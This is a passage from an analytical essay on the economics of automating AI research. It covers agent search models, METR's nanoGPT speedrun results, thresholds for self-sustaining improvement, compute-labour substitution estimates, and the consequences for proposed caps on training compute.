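The original agent has already found nearly everything it can reach, so doubling its speed hardly helps. Speed can matter more early in a search. At a rate of 0.5, the original agent would leave 76% of the improvements unfound. Doubling that rate would lower that share to 62%, while raising the reach to 0.8 would lower it to 69%.

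The rate combines the first section's hit rate and throughput. Reach is similar to the first section's reachability, but the model makes it absolute. An agent in the model never finds a high apple, however much anyone spends, whereas a real agent may have a small chance. The model also fixes the number of apples, so a discovery never creates more. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that in practice human discoveries open up new improvements for agents.

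### Agents first, then people

The model also shows how to divide a budget. Suppose people find improvements at a rate of 1, and agents have a rate of 5 and a reach of 0.6. At first, money spent on agents brings three times the progress of money spent on people. Agents remain the better investment until the share of low apples still on the tree falls to

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda} \times \frac{r_H}{r_A - r_H}$$

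which is one sixth here. Getting that far takes about 0.36 units of spending on agents, and the rest of the money should go to people. With a total budget of one unit, this plan leaves 26% of the improvements, compared with 37% for people alone and 40% for agents alone.

An agent with a rate of 10 would deserve only 0.26 units because it finishes its part of the work sooner. An agent with a rate of 5 and a reach of 0.8 would deserve 0.55.

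Progress therefore comes in jumps. A more capable model quickly finds the improvements that have come within its reach, and then progress returns to the human pace. The jump doesn't change that pace, because each unit of human effort still finds the same fraction of the remaining improvements. Running the same agent twice doesn't double the gain.

Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smoother than this, because companies release models often and keep improving the software around them, and because agents also help people with their own research.

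The size of the jumps is uncertain. Cunningham and Shetty put the value of agents in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one place and around a month in another. They base the one-month figure on what they call a very loose reading of the evidence.

METR (2026) tested the idea on the nanoGPT speedrun. Six agents started from record 78 and could each spend up to about $10,000 on model use and experiments. When METR rechecked the results, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had found no real improvement. Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5%.

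METR estimated that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% improvement. It based this on interviews with two contestants and an AI system's estimates of the work behind each record. At $2,500 per 1% improvement, the agents were worth the money only up to budgets of between $0 and $3,300. These break-even budgets depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. Opus 4.8's would be $120 if a 1% improvement cost people $1,000, and $14,400 if it cost them $10,000.

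The agents' gains leveled off, as the apple-picking model predicts. The cost for humans to achieve a 1% improvement also stayed about the same while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, although METR doubts this would hold over a wider range. But these results come from one task, and developers have since replaced all the models tested.

### When does improvement sustain itself?

Agents can also improve the methods that produce the next agents. In Cunningham and Shetty's version of the model for this case, each generation picks every apple within its reach, and the total number picked determines the reach of the next generation. Let $f(\lambda)$ be the density of apples just above the agents' current reach, and let $k$ be how much further the next generation can reach for each extra unit of apples. Without further human effort, improvement sustains itself if

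$$f(\lambda)\,k > 1$$

Suppose a new generation reaches one percentage point higher than the last. If $f(\lambda)k$ is 0.8, the next gains are 0.8 points, then 0.64, and so on, and the total gain, including the first point, levels off at five points. If $f(\lambda)k$ is 1.2, the gains grow to 1.2 points, then 1.44, then 1.73.

The density can vary along the tree, so progress could accelerate for a few generations and then stall. Cunningham and Shetty guess that the tree has many low apples in areas where tests take few resources, such as prompting a trained model. They expect fewer in pretraining, where it takes many resources to learn whether a change works at full size. They offer this version only as a proof of concept, and nobody has measured $f$ or $k$.

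### Models with lasting acceleration

Most economic models of AI research describe the state of technology with a single number, so they don't distinguish between easy and hard improvements. In some of these models AI multiplies the output of human researchers, and in others it replaces the researchers. Cunningham and Shetty point out that both kinds predict a lasting acceleration as AI improves, whereas their own model predicts a jump.

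Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how progress accelerates when AI has replaced researchers. AI labour equals the available compute multiplied by the AI's efficiency, so doubling efficiency doubles the workforce on the same computers. Progress speeds up only if the larger workforce outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

The Stockfish estimates in the second section imply that doubling both the input and the program's efficiency would slow progress by about 6%. If doubling the input alone made progress 50% faster rather than the estimated 31%, each doubling of both would speed progress up by about 8%, and the acceleration would continue.

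*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for links between fields and for the money AI earns, which pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to unlimited growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

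Ord objects that these equations leave out the time each generation takes. If every generation takes three months, only eight fit into two years, and growth can be very fast but never infinite. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years. Real training runs and tests have a minimum length, so Ord expects the most extreme growth to end when developers can't shorten the cycle any further.

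*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) comes closer to the apple-picking model because it separates two effects of better technology: AI gets more research done with the same compute, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. The tasks are complements, so plenty of one can't make up for too little of another. Greater efficiency alone therefore leaves research limited by the tasks that only people can do. The paper's model leaves out the compute that experiments and training need.

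*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a "growth spurt", a case between a single jump and lasting acceleration. Suppose a training run spends 50 hours on each of two processes, and AI can speed up only one of them. Halving that process's time saves 25 hours, and halving it again saves 12.5. However good the AI gets, the run still takes more than 50 hours, because the other process doesn't get faster.

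Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated how close AI research is to accelerating on its own. In their model, this happens if each extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index raises research output by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Anthropic's staff have reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they also think the gain per point has been rising, so the estimate doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

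### Can researchers make up for a lack of compute?

A larger AI workforce may not help much if it has to wait for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily research labour can replace compute, as measured by the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, companies use about $\sigma$% more compute per employee. When $\sigma$ is above 1, more labour can keep raising output with the same compute, for example through better-designed experiments, but when $\sigma$ is below 1, the amount of compute limits output no matter how much labour is added.

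One study estimated $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimate was 2.58 when the study measured raw compute, and −0.10 when it measured how many experiments near the size of the largest models that compute could run. The study's model doesn't allow negative values, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace such experiments at all.

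The same history can support both answers, as a made-up example shows. Suppose compute becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages, and companies use 100 times more of it per employee. Companies seem to switch readily to the cheaper input, and $\sigma$ is 2. But suppose the largest models also need 1,000 times more compute. A full-size experiment then costs 100 times more relative to wages, and companies can run only a tenth as many per employee. That drop is much smaller than the price increase, so $\sigma$ is 0.5.

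The estimates therefore differ on what researchers need. If small experiments are enough, cheaper compute has given researchers far more of them, but if experiments have to grow with the largest models, researchers have become short of them.

The data can't settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if this ratio changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The first estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. Another method lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1.

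Whitfill and Wu consider an explosion in software progress plausible if $\sigma$ is above 1. If it is below 1, an explosion would require each improvement to make the next one easier to find, which they consider unlikely. Whitfill has since added that $\sigma$ could fall over time, in which case progress would speed up sharply and then die down.

A value of $\sigma$ below 1 doesn't rule out a large acceleration. According to Forethought's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, in a standard formula with $\sigma$ at about 0.83, unlimited AI labour speeds up progress by a factor of about 30 before lack of compute prevents any further increase.

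Better predictions from small experiments could loosen the limit that compute places on research. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, researchers who can predict full-size results from runs a thousandth of the size get a thousand times as many useful experiments from the same compute. If AI keeps improving these predictions, the effective supply of experiments grows without more computers.

### Methods that more compute unlocks

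Compute may also determine which methods are worth finding. In Forethought's account, improvements come from separate pools. Each pool becomes available when training runs are large enough for its methods to help, and researchers then gradually use it up.

This picture follows from the scale-dependent gains described earlier, and it also affects how many attempts a search needs. A method whose advantage grows with compute is easier to notice in larger experiments. In Forethought's example, a badly built Transformer at today's scale would still beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100, compared with 1,000 for a good one, so researchers wouldn't need much research taste to see the difference.

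Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version as an equation. If $A$ is the quality of the available methods and $T$ is training compute, capability is

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

With $T = 10$, raising $A$ from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until compute increases.

Efficiency could improve more slowly if compute stays fixed. Forethought used projections by Gundlach and colleagues to calculate that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew, but would have risen only 155-fold at a constant $10^{18}$ FLOP. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 7 months, compared with about every 13 months at fixed compute. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, so progress at fixed compute would be much slower still without another improvement that large.

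If larger scales make new methods useful, that can also raise a forecast, because past pools of methods are then a poor guide to later ones. An AI workforce that starts with training runs of $10^{32}$ FLOP might find many methods that were useless at $10^{27}$. Forethought thinks larger scales probably offer more room for improvement, partly by analogy with organising people, where there is more to gain from organising 10,000 well than ten. It offers this only as an analogy and considers the question open.

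### How could anyone tell the difference?

Each explanation leads to different expectations:

| What to look at | Agents search faster | Better models extend agents' reach | More compute unlocks methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new agent on an old task | Levels off at the same point, but sooner | Levels off at a better result | No better unless it can use more compute |
| Progress under a cap on training size | Continues until known kinds of improvement run out | Continues if models can still get better | Slows sharply |
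| New methods tried in small models | Help | Usually help | Help much less than in large models |

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers can give old and new agents the same starting program and let each work until its gains level off. METR's experiment did roughly this, and the newer models levelled off at better results, which suggests that they can explore a larger design space. A chart of overall progress is a poor test because frequent releases could make many jumps look like a smooth line.

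But a longer reach in this sense doesn't require a new kind of design. The contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as mostly "fiddling with knobs". Older agents had failed to find these settings, but people could have tried them at any time.

To test whether progress has depended on more compute, researchers could take methods that the largest models use today and measure their gains in small models. If most of the gain disappears, those methods depended on more compute. But the test would cover only methods that researchers found while compute was growing, and they might have looked for different ones if it had been scarce.

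### What follows for limits on training size?

Some proposals to slow AI development would cap the size of training runs. Forethought discusses one such proposal, an international agreement with a limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, which would steadily weaken the cap. It therefore also recommends restricting research into better methods, though it says this would normally be a bad idea.

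How soon a model could fit under the compute cap depends on the pace of progress on fixed compute. A model that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP today needs a 100-fold efficiency gain, which would take about four years if efficiency triples each year and about seven if it doubles every 13 months. Forethought concludes that if most gains depend on scale, a cap would work better than its supporters expect, and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

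The opposite policy looks less promising. A plan called AI 2040 would let training runs grow from $10^{26}$ to $10^{32}$ FLOP by 2035 while slowing the improvement of methods. Forethought doubts that this would work, because larger runs would keep opening new pools of methods and make those methods easy to find.

Cunningham and colleagues object to relying on a cap on compute because past progress at a fixed scale may understate what researchers could achieve under one. Researchers may have found methods that suit large models because companies kept buying more compute. A long-term cap would give them a reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent.

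Better data could also weaken a cap. The 12-fold gain from newer datasets appeared in models trained with at most $10^{19}$ FLOP, far below the proposed limit. Forethought's argument also depends on reinforcement learning bringing larger gains at larger scale, which is unsettled.

Companies already have much of the information that would help resolve these disagreements. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists visibility into the automation of AI research as its first policy priority. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their methods are improving, how they divide research spending between people and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They also suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute to measure directly how well one can replace the other. A cheaper option is to ask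 research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.
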